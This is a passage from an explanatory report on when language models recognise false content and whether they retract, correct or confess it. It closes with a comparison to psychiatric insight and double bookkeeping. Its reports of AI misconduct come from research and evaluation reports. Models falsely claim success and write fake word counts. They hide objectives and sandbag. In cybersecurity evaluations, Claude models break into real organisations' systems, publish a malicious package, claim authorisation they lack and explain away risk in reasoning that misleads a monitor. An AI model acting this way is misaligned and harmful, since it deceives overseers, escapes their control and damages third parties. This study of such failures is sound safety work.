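Drifting off topic is a different failure from stating a falsehood. Talk of body positions plainly doesn't answer a question about probability, but "2008" is a plausible launch date for the Model S to anyone who doesn't know the real one. The restart rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would catch false claims. Two findings do apply to false claims. A model can sometimes correct its output while the cause of the error is still active, and getting it to try more often doesn't necessarily make its corrections better. The trivia results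 show a similar separation between noticing factual errors and correcting them.

Recovery isn't always desirable, either. A model that resists steering toward irrelevant topics might also resist steering meant to make its answers more truthful.

### When models take back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models retract false answers without being asked to check them. They asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The researchers kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then began a reply with the wrong answer and let the model continue.

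The models retracted 11–26% of these wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which asked for the child of a named person, they retracted only 1.5–15%. Most of the retractions were justified.

The models had the knowledge they needed, so they either registered the error without admitting it or did not register it while answering. Yang and Jia tested this with truth probes trained on other questions. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting retractions. Yang and Jia conclude that the models believed their wrong answers when they gave them. If so, the models did not register the error, even though they state the contradicting fact when asked a simple question.

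The probes might instead have measured how committed the model was to its answer, as the probe in *Not One Belief* seems to have done. Such a measure would also predict retractions, but it would not show whether the model registered the answer as false.

Yang and Jia showed that the probed signal affects behaviour by steering the internal state toward "incorrect" or "correct" at the last token of the answer. Steering toward "incorrect" made models retract more than 70% of all answers, though about half of the answers were right. Steering toward "correct" almost eliminated retractions. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B steered toward "incorrect" retracted 97% of its wrong answers and, by calculation, about the same share of its right ones, so the steering did not help it distinguish between them.

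The steering worked better when it was applied only where a separate probe judged the answer wrong. Llama then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, and 81% of its retractions were justified.

Some failures to retract happened simply because the model ended its sentence right after the answer. Unsteered Llama did this 74% of the time on the questions about birthplace and profession. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to go on, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children.

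Training helped more. After learning from labeled examples to write that an answer "is" or "is not" correct, Llama retracted 85% of wrong answers on the first set and 90% on the second. The original probes also separated its right and wrong answers better after training. Training may have worked here and not in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment because the model learned from the labels which answers were wrong, and retracting an answer doesn't require finding a better one. However, the test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions.

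### The same error in someone else's words

Models correct errors more readily when the errors appear to come from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error from the user)

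A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when the error it must correct is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct these errors but didn't start to on their own. Tsui suggests that they had rarely seen corrections in training. In five common collections of training conversations, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the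 other.

Planted errors exaggerate how much this matters in practice. Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, so they may not have known that most of the others were wrong.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in models' reasoning and asked the models to check that reasoning. They then repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labeled as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements made the model significantly more likely to name the error and reject it. In arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B did so in none of 30 cases when the claim was only in its own reasoning and in 87% when the claim also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim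 inside the model's own reasoning barely helped in a test on Qwen2.5-72B, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. The researchers used only tasks on which the model had first failed to correct the error, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. When the researchers scored only the final answer, moving the claim made no significant difference. A silent correction may be enough for someone who reads only the final answer, but not for an agent that keeps working from the transcript.

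### How stable admissions are

A model that cannot fix an error can still admit it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this behaviour survives training that rewards only success. The main task required the model to combine four numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure, then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds, rewarding correct solutions and ignoring what the model said about failures.

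The 20 models solved 34–49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9–28% of their failures, and in the remainder they neither admitted failure nor claimed success. In the most extreme of eight further tests, the researchers restored one model to its state halfway through training and repeated the second half ten times, changing only the random sampling. The share of failures admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten runs.

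Admissions probably varied so widely because the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged them, so chance could push them either way. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when nothing in the prompt determined whether to include it. When the researchers trained the model to use the phrase after one marker and omit it after another, the model followed the rule perfectly in nearly all runs.

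Inserting the paragraph break that came before failure reports in the model's training made its admissions more consistent, but telling it that it had failed did not. In this format, whether the model admitted a failure therefore depended partly on a learned cue for starting the report. Feng and colleagues caution that this does not show whether a model that did not admit an error had recognised it.

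Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed problems roughly halved the variation between runs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it also cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures and silent failures from 21% to 2%. The smaller model solved somewhat fewer problems as a result.

These experiments used problems that the starting model had failed and admitted failing. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread, so the instability does not occur in every model. It is still a risk to test for, because a model may stop admitting errors after further training even if its accuracy barely changes.

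### Confessions

Developers can also reward admissions directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. A system message prompts the model to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties.

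Two separate rewards apply:

answer reward = correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities

confession reward = honesty and completeness of the report

The confession never affects the answer's reward, so a model that cheats on a task and then confesses can keep whatever it gained by cheating and also earn the reward for honesty. OpenAI applied confession training 25% of the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter.

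In one example that comes close to known-false content, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had met the requirement. In its confession, it reported that it had not kept to the word counts and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

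The letter still contained the false counts after the confession. OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." Someone who reads only the answer is still misled, and an agent may already have acted on a false claim by the time it confesses.

OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of failures. If so, a model that broke instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, would have left 22% of those failures unconfessed.

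*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more reward on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its own grader, an honest confession earns more as long as that grader accepts it more than half the time. Getting an honest confession accepted should be easy, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

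OpenAI tested this idea on word-count tasks, deliberately using a weak grader for both outputs. The model learned to fool the grader with false counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it confessed nearly every time it had failed. This is good evidence that the two rewards can encourage different behavior, at least when the cheating is easy to describe and check.

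### Whether such reports can be trusted

In OpenAI's tests, most unconfessed failures came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. A confession can therefore help when a model has registered that its output is false, but not when it repeats a misconception it takes to be true. The tests show that the model reports many of its failures when asked, but because they contained few cases in which it tried to hide something in the confession itself, they provide little evidence about whether the training would stop a model that wanted to lie.

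In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that had hidden objectives and denied them when asked. The researchers trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, and the trained models also admitted their hidden objectives. The F1 score for detecting these objectives, which is 1 only if questioning finds every one and raises no false alarms, was 0 for the original model and 0.98 after training. The trained models also revealed 28–100% of the details of their objectives. Training models to admit small factual errors can therefore lead them to admit more serious secrets, at least ones that researchers set up for the test.

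In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. But its confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly to avoid a consequence of doing well. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid the consequence.

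Barak and colleagues also gave a monitoring system the model's confession, its written reasoning, or both. In many cases the confession was less useful than the reasoning, though some of these tests looked for the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions are not designed to report. In a confession, the model answers the questions the developer thought to ask, so the confession can miss problems that the reasoning would reveal.

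Confessions could also become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that this would favour both models that behave well and models that hide bad behaviour. Rewarding honesty also works only if the model is already honest some of the time. In tests on programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could make admissions more frequent while they still appeared in the model's sampled responses, but could not bring them back once they had disappeared.

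## When what a model has learned conflicts with what it is told

A model's weights stay fixed after training while the world changes, so developers supply newer facts in the prompt. To answer correctly, the model has to use these facts instead of the outdated ones it learned. But prompts also contain errors, and a model that always follows the prompt will repeat them.

### Outdated facts in the weights

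A model that gives an outdated answer may also have learned the newer fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches, and tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. When the question gave no date, each model favored the earlier office-holder in 53–54% of cases, often because it didn't know the later one. The researchers then kept only the changes where a model could produce the newer name when given a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, depending on the model, it preferred the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one.

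In such cases the model's weights contain both names, but the model gives the wrong one. Starting the question with a date made it give the newer name in 61–81% of these cases. Some of this success is due to selection, because the researchers had picked cases in which a dated question favored the newer name. A probe could barely predict which questions would cause the problem (AUROC 0.47–0.66), so a developer would have to add the date to every question.

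Models also store a current year of their own. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking models for the year directly and by inferring it from grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and after a future year with "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones. The researchers then repeated both tests with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 stated in the system prompt.

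| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Year implied by grammar matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, trained with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |

Most of these models gave the supplied year when asked, but an older year still shaped their grammar. The test is strict because it requires an exact match and includes years that few users would give, such as 1950. OLMo2-1B did better with a year close to its training data. Its grammar implied 2029 when the prompt gave that year, but 2024 when the prompt gave 2041.

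Models are often given facts in documents. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. Accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 points lower on the altered versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. When the models answered reasoning questions incorrectly, they gave the original fact only 1.0–3.2% of the time.

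These figures come from documents in which every detail had been changed, and an invented company in an invented city is unlikely to prompt a model to recall the real one. Outdated facts usually concern people or companies that the model knows, so documents that mix real and invented details are a closer comparison. Accuracy was lowest when about half of the details had been changed.

Having a model look facts up as it writes also works well. *KARLA* (2026) describes one such system, which reached 96.1% accuracy as soon as the researchers replaced its knowledge base, whereas retraining models on the new facts took hundreds of steps. However, the system sometimes gave the memorised answer instead of the one it had looked up.

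A model can repeat an outdated fact even when the correction is available. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model often did this with a fact from an older text, although the correction was in the same prompt. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) describes a similar tendency, especially in larger models, to rely on stored knowledge when the prompt contains evidence both for and against it.

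A model can also return to an old fact while reasoning. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that some models trained on replacement facts used a new fact when they answered at once, but when they reasoned first, they recalled it, called it "fictional" and went back to the old one. The paper counts this as a failed update. But one of the replacement facts was that the official language of Japan is Swedish. The model was right to reject that, though the same behaviour would be a fault if the new fact were true.

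### False claims in the prompt

Models often accept false updates about as readily as true ones. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, when an update named the question, the model was nearly as likely to adopt it if it was false as if it was true.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models repeated the wrong answer. The last row comes from 100 questions and a prompt that also warned the document might contain errors.

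| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence placed before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| False sentence shown after the model had answered | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 70.8% |

DeepSeek's figure in the second row is low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

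Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without help, and GPT-5.5 only 62%, so many of these sentences did not contradict anything the models had learned. In a further test, Jeripity Venkata quoted the model's earlier answer back to it, added the false sentence and asked again. Claude gave the false answer on 93.2% of the questions it had originally got right, and GPT-5.5 did so on 98.2%.

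A prompt that gives a sentence and then asks a question about it can reasonably be read as a request to use the sentence. The models may have used the false sentence because they thought they had been asked to, without accepting the claim. The last row of the table supports this explanation for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which nearly always ignored the sentence once they had permission to. Llama and DeepSeek often repeated it even then.

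Users rarely give such an instruction, and their errors are often incidental to what they want. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested this situation with requests from a student preparing for an exam, who wanted search terms related to a false statement, and from a professor, who wanted academic papers on it. As described earlier, most of the models challenged the statement less often in response to such requests than when a user asked whether it was true.

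The corrections the models did give were often unclear. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the claim was wrong. The rest only hedged, for example by calling it an oversimplification. Across all replies to these requests, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its replies. Most models tended to put the agreement first.

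The researchers tested whether readers noticed by asking 300 people to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect.

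The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback. The participants were also paid to list search terms, so they had little reason to look for corrections, though the same is true of many real users. A study that counts any sign of pushback as a success will therefore overstate how often the user learns that the claim is false.

### Convincing figures and unpredictable questions

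A prompt can also mislead a model by making a question look answerable. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher after a set period, such as ten trading days. The models could give a forecast, search the web or decline on the grounds that nobody can know. On 40 cases, they gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% with two past prices and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators. When the panel did contain the answer to a question, they answered almost perfectly, so they had no trouble reading it.

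Aggarwal tested whether the information in the panel mattered. In a separate experiment with 24 cases, he replaced six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date. The models gave forecasts about as often as they did with the real figures.

| Share of questions on which models gave a forecast | Short panel | Full panel, real figures | Full panel, false indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
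| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| All 12 models | 24.5% | 37.6% | 38.3% |

Replacing every number on the panel gave an average of 36.8%, but four models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. Most of the effect comes from the three Claude models.

Aggarwal made the false figures consistent with one another so that the models could not detect the change, so the figures are not known-false content. The models did seem to know that the question had no knowable answer. When he told them to classify the question before acting, they labeled it unknowable 90% of the time with the full panel. After giving that label, with or without the panel, they made a forecast in only 0.4% of cases.

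Most of the forecasts were also close to 50%, with an average distance of only 7.7 points when the full panel was used. Counting only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% would reduce the 54.0% figure to 7.5%. A forecast that gives a 55% chance of a rise expresses little confidence. Still, the forecasts scored worse than a constant answer of 50% would have, so clients would have been better off without them.

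Aggarwal also trained a model with 3 billion weights to decline such questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. After training, the model gave no forecasts on the original 40 cases. But whether the training worked depended on the format of the reply. When the format left no room for reasoning, some versions called the search tool instead of declining, although no search can reveal a future price. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, gave a forecast for every unpredictable question about cryptocurrency and the weather.

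### False task descriptions

In 2026, Claude models acted on a false description of their task while working on cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of these incidents in July and suggested that the models had believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

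The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

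The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but not that it did so during the run. The separate copies were asked a direct question and had not read that they were offline. During the run, recognition counted only if the model volunteered it, and in 27% of its actions it did not address the question.

Anthropic's other tests come closer to showing what the model registered during the run. In one, researchers paused the transcript just after the model settled on its plan and asked about possible effects on real systems. Up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged them. Over the whole run, 27% of answers acknowledged possible harm when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also translated the model's internal states into text. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, the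 translation indicated that the environment was real. The translation tool can invent content, and Anthropic considers this result inconclusive on its own.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. When asked, it claimed to be authorised 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that no one had. Opus 4.7 could identify the false claim when questioned but did not check it while working, like the model that used a false law of gravity and rejected it only when asked to find an error.

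A third model, which Anthropic had not released, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome was partly luck.

Outdated knowledge of the date may have contributed to such mistakes. The unreleased model raised the possibility that it was inside a "future-dated" copy of the internet. In a later test, a model argued that security certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025, although the prompt gave the date as August 2026. Both models took a correct date as evidence that their environment was fake.

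The false claim also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read them alongside the model's reasoning, compared with about half when it read the actions alone, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias when trained on more tasks that it could not complete and that rewarded it for accepting failure.

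### What separates the successes from the failures

Models give more weight to a claim that seems to come from an authority. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models challenged false statements less often when the user attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. Deferring to the textbook makes sense when a model is uncertain, since textbooks are usually more reliable, but not when it has already learned that the statement is false. Models can also reject a source that is plainly irrelevant. When Aggarwal showed them a panel for a different asset, they gave forecasts only 3.5% of the time.

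An instruction works best when it makes the model examine the claim it is relying on. When models were told to consider first whether the question was answerable, forecasts fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, compared with 47.6% for a paragraph of the same length that asked them to be thorough. In the pushback study, starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute" led to more corrections, though some models also challenged true statements more often.

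The incidents show the same pattern. Adding evidence that Opus 4.7's target was a real company barely changed how often the model engaged with it (69% before, 67% after), because the model already had that information. A notice that access was not permitted reduced engagement to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. For Mythos 5, the disputed claim was that the environment was simulated. At one decision point, hints that the target might be real raised the share of replies mentioning that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

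Few of these experiments changed only the stakes, but the follow-up questions suggest that higher stakes can lead a model to revise its beliefs instead of its actions. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Under the threshold rule described earlier, that could be enough reason to stop if the harm were serious. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%. When it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In 225 of 300 replies, the unreleased model said it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

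Long tasks make these problems worse. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if three of the model's turns came in between. When answering the researchers' questions, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 15% of answers by the 250th of its roughly 1,900 actions, and in almost none by the time it published the package. It kept rereading its earlier statements that everything was simulated, which may have reinforced the false claim.

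A model also needs an acceptable way to stop. The early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command did not work, and the model went on to break into a real system. When Anthropic gave it a working command and promised not to penalise it for stopping, it quit in every replay that began when its original target disappeared. In replays that began later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit only 40% of the time. Aggarwal's models could decline from the start, but they still gave a forecast more than half the time when shown a full panel.

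## Patients who recognise a symptom as false and still have it

Several of the models described so far relied on a claim even though they could identify it as false when asked. Some psychiatric patients still hear a voice or have an idea that they recognise as false, but do not act on it. Most research on such patients concerns schizophrenia, whose main symptoms include hallucinations and delusions.

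### Hallucinations, delusions and remission

The traditional definition of a hallucination is a perception without an object, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. According to *The CHALLENGE trial*, the published plan for a therapy trial, about 75% of people with schizophrenia report auditory hallucinations. The voices often criticise them and may order them to hurt themselves or others. Almost a third of patients still have psychotic symptoms despite medication.

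The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines a delusion as a false belief about the outside world that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary, and that others in the person's culture do not ordinarily share. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, describe a young woman who believed that she was dead. She accepted that dead people do not usually move or talk, and that she did both, but she still believed she was dead.

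Under a common definition of remission, a patient may still have mild symptoms, such as hearing a faint or occasional voice. *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026) used this definition, in which clinicians rate eight symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 and none may score above 3 (mild). The original definition also required scores to stay this low for six months.

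Insight without remission means recognising a symptom as a symptom while it continues. For example, a person can hear a voice and know that nobody is speaking. The idea is harder to apply to delusions, because the DSM-5 definition requires firm belief, so someone who fully recognises a delusion as false no longer has it, though a strong feeling that the idea is true can remain. *Decreased insight, but not self-stigma or belief about medicine* reports a similar difference among long-stay hospital patients, in whom poorer insight went with more severe delusions but had no significant link with hallucinations. The link with delusions is partly a matter of definition, since a delusion that the patient doubts counts as less severe.

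### The three parts of clinical insight

In *Insight and Psychosis*, David (1990) proposed that insight has three overlapping parts: recognising that one has a mental illness, relabelling unusual experiences as symptoms, and accepting treatment. Psychiatrists had previously treated insight as something a patient either had or lacked.

Suppose a man hears his neighbour threatening him through the wall. He shows awareness of illness if he agrees that he has a mental disorder, and he relabels the symptom if he attributes the voice to that disorder rather than to the neighbour. He might take his medication only because it helps him sleep and still be sure that the neighbour is real and dangerous. Of these three responses, relabelling comes closest to recognising that the content is false.

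A patient can appear to have all three without much understanding. Van Camp, Sabbe and Oldenburg (2017), in *Cognitive insight*, point out that people may admit they are mentally ill and take their medication without fully understanding the illness. The German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had already noticed that some long-term patients picked up clinical vocabulary without really reassessing their experiences. Many studies measure insight with a single overall rating, which cannot show whether a patient has relabelled a particular voice or idea.

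### Cognitive insight and the Beck scale

Cognitive insight is the ability to question and revise one's own beliefs, whether or not they concern illness. The usual measure is the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, a questionnaire that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues published in 2004. Nine of its 15 items measure self-reflectiveness, or openness to other explanations and to feedback. The other six measure self-certainty, or confidence in one's own judgment. The paper *The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale (BCIS)*, which tested a Taiwanese version, lists "I have jumped to conclusions too fast" as a self-reflectiveness item and "My interpretations of my experiences are definitely right" as a self-certainty item.

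composite score = self-reflectiveness − self-certainty

A person who scores 14 for self-reflectiveness and 8 for self-certainty has the same composite score, 6, as a person who scores 8 and 2, although the first is both more willing to consider alternatives and more certain of being right. Researchers also haven't agreed on a cut-off for good cognitive insight. Of the studies that Van Camp and colleagues reviewed, one found that a score of 3 separated patients from people without psychiatric illness, another found no usable cut-off, and a third counted scores of 8 or more as high.

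The scale also relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking. In one study, patients with active delusions rated themselves as more self-reflective than patients without current symptoms. They may have been considering alternatives but been too confident to change their minds, or they may have misjudged their own openness. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using a questionnaire alone.

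Clinical and cognitive insight are only modestly related. Van Camp and colleagues list 13 studies that found a link and six that did not. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition* (Chen and Gao, 2026) describes a group of patients whose clinical insight improved over a year while their composite scores on the Beck scale fell. These patients may have learned from doctors and relatives that they had an illness without becoming more willing to question their beliefs in general.

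### How common poor insight is, and what predicts it

Chen and Gao put the share of schizophrenia patients with impaired insight at 50–80%. A 1973 World Health Organization study found that almost nine in ten lacked insight. Such figures depend heavily on when researchers assess patients. *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse* followed 88 patients after a first episode of psychosis. At the start 16% had insight, rising to 69% after a month and 87% after a year. Their delusions and hallucinations also became much milder over that year, so many gained insight as their symptoms receded.

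Poor insight in psychosis is only weakly related to general trouble with thinking. *Insight in psychosis and neuropsychological function* (Aleman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) combined 35 studies of 2,354 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between insight and performance on cognitive tests. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 3%. The correlation was 0.14 for intelligence tests and 0.23 for a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning and the person has to notice. Even the card-sorting figure leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

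Later work has not found a stronger link between insight and cognitive ability. Chen and Gao report that the largest analysis so far, of 123 studies and almost 15,000 people, found that different cognitive abilities had correlations with insight of only 0.04 to 0.13 in size. The correlations were larger for the ability to work out what other people are thinking (0.23) and for the severity of delusions and hallucinations (0.28). Chen and Gao suggest that insight depends more on whether people can form a coherent account of their own life and mind, for example that the voices they hear are symptoms that get worse under stress. No study has yet tested their full explanation.

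Nilsson, Nordgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, examined whether poor insight comes from disturbances of the basic sense of self, such as feeling that one's thoughts are not one's own. Of 67 patients who were not acutely ill, 46 had impaired insight. These 46 reported more of the disturbances than the other 21 but did not have more severe delusions, hallucinations or depression. Their average intelligence score was also slightly higher, at 102.6 compared with 96.0. Nilsson and colleagues speculate that less intelligent patients may find it hard to explain that they regard an experience as unreal in one sense and true in another. The disturbances accounted for only about 8% of the variation in insight, so they also leave most of it unexplained.

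### Insight while the symptom continues

Some patients have insight without remission. In Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues' study, patients who had reached remission after four weeks of treatment scored 5.5 out of 7 for insight on average, and the rest scored 4.4, but the groups overlapped a good deal. If scores were normally distributed with the reported spread, a randomly chosen patient not in remission would have better insight than a randomly chosen patient in remission about 27% of the time. However, some patients may have missed remission because of symptoms such as social withdrawal rather than voices or delusions.

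Two small brain-imaging studies compared people who heard voices and had insight with people who heard voices and lacked it. *Distinct pattern of cerebral blood flow alterations specific to schizophrenics* studied nine patients in each group. Their overall symptom scores were almost identical, but the voices were milder in the patients with insight, and milder voices may be easier to recognise as symptoms. *Without insight accompanied with deteriorated brain functional alterations in healthy individuals* studied about 15 otherwise healthy young people in each group. Their voices were about equally severe, but those with insight functioned better in daily life, scoring 82 out of 100 compared with 75. Insight may have helped them to cope, but people who are coping well may also find it easier to recognise a voice as a hallucination.

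The clearest examples come from outside schizophrenia. *Persistent auditory hallucinations despite hearing aid use in bilateral sensorineural hearing loss* describes a patient who heard voices, apparently because of hearing loss rather than psychosis. Doctors repeatedly admitted the patient to hospital and tried antipsychotic drugs before they recognised this. The voices persisted and were distressing, but the patient knew they were not real and continued to function normally.

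### Double bookkeeping

Patients can refrain from acting on a delusion without recognising that it is false. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the concept of schizophrenia, noticed that patients who believed they were emperors or popes mostly did ordinary work, and that no patient who believed he was a general tried to behave like one. In 1911 he called this double bookkeeping, because the patients seemed to keep separate accounts of a psychotic reality and the shared one.

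In *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020) give modern examples from their clinical work. One patient claimed that CIA agents surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, then calmly went out to a kiosk to buy an ice cream. Another said the nurses were trying to poison him but gladly ate the food they served.

Parnas and colleagues argue that such patients live with two kinds of reality and judge them by different standards. The psychotic reality can feel truer and more profound than the shared one. Because it does not depend on ordinary evidence, patients may see no need to check it or to resolve its contradiction with the shared one. During acute psychosis, patients tend to confuse the two realities and may act on their delusions.

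One of their own cases suggests that the separation is not always complete even outside such crises. A woman sometimes heard her mother talking about her when her mother was not there. When she confronted her mother, her mother denied it. The woman did not know whether to believe the voice or the denial, so she was treating both as evidence about the same event.

Double bookkeeping can also look like recovery. In a teaching interview, a patient in remission described her past psychotic episodes and said she no longer had strange ideas. Her first episode had begun with a feeling that someone had bugged her telephone. When the supervisor asked why anyone would have done that, she said she still wondered why.

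### The 2023 interview study

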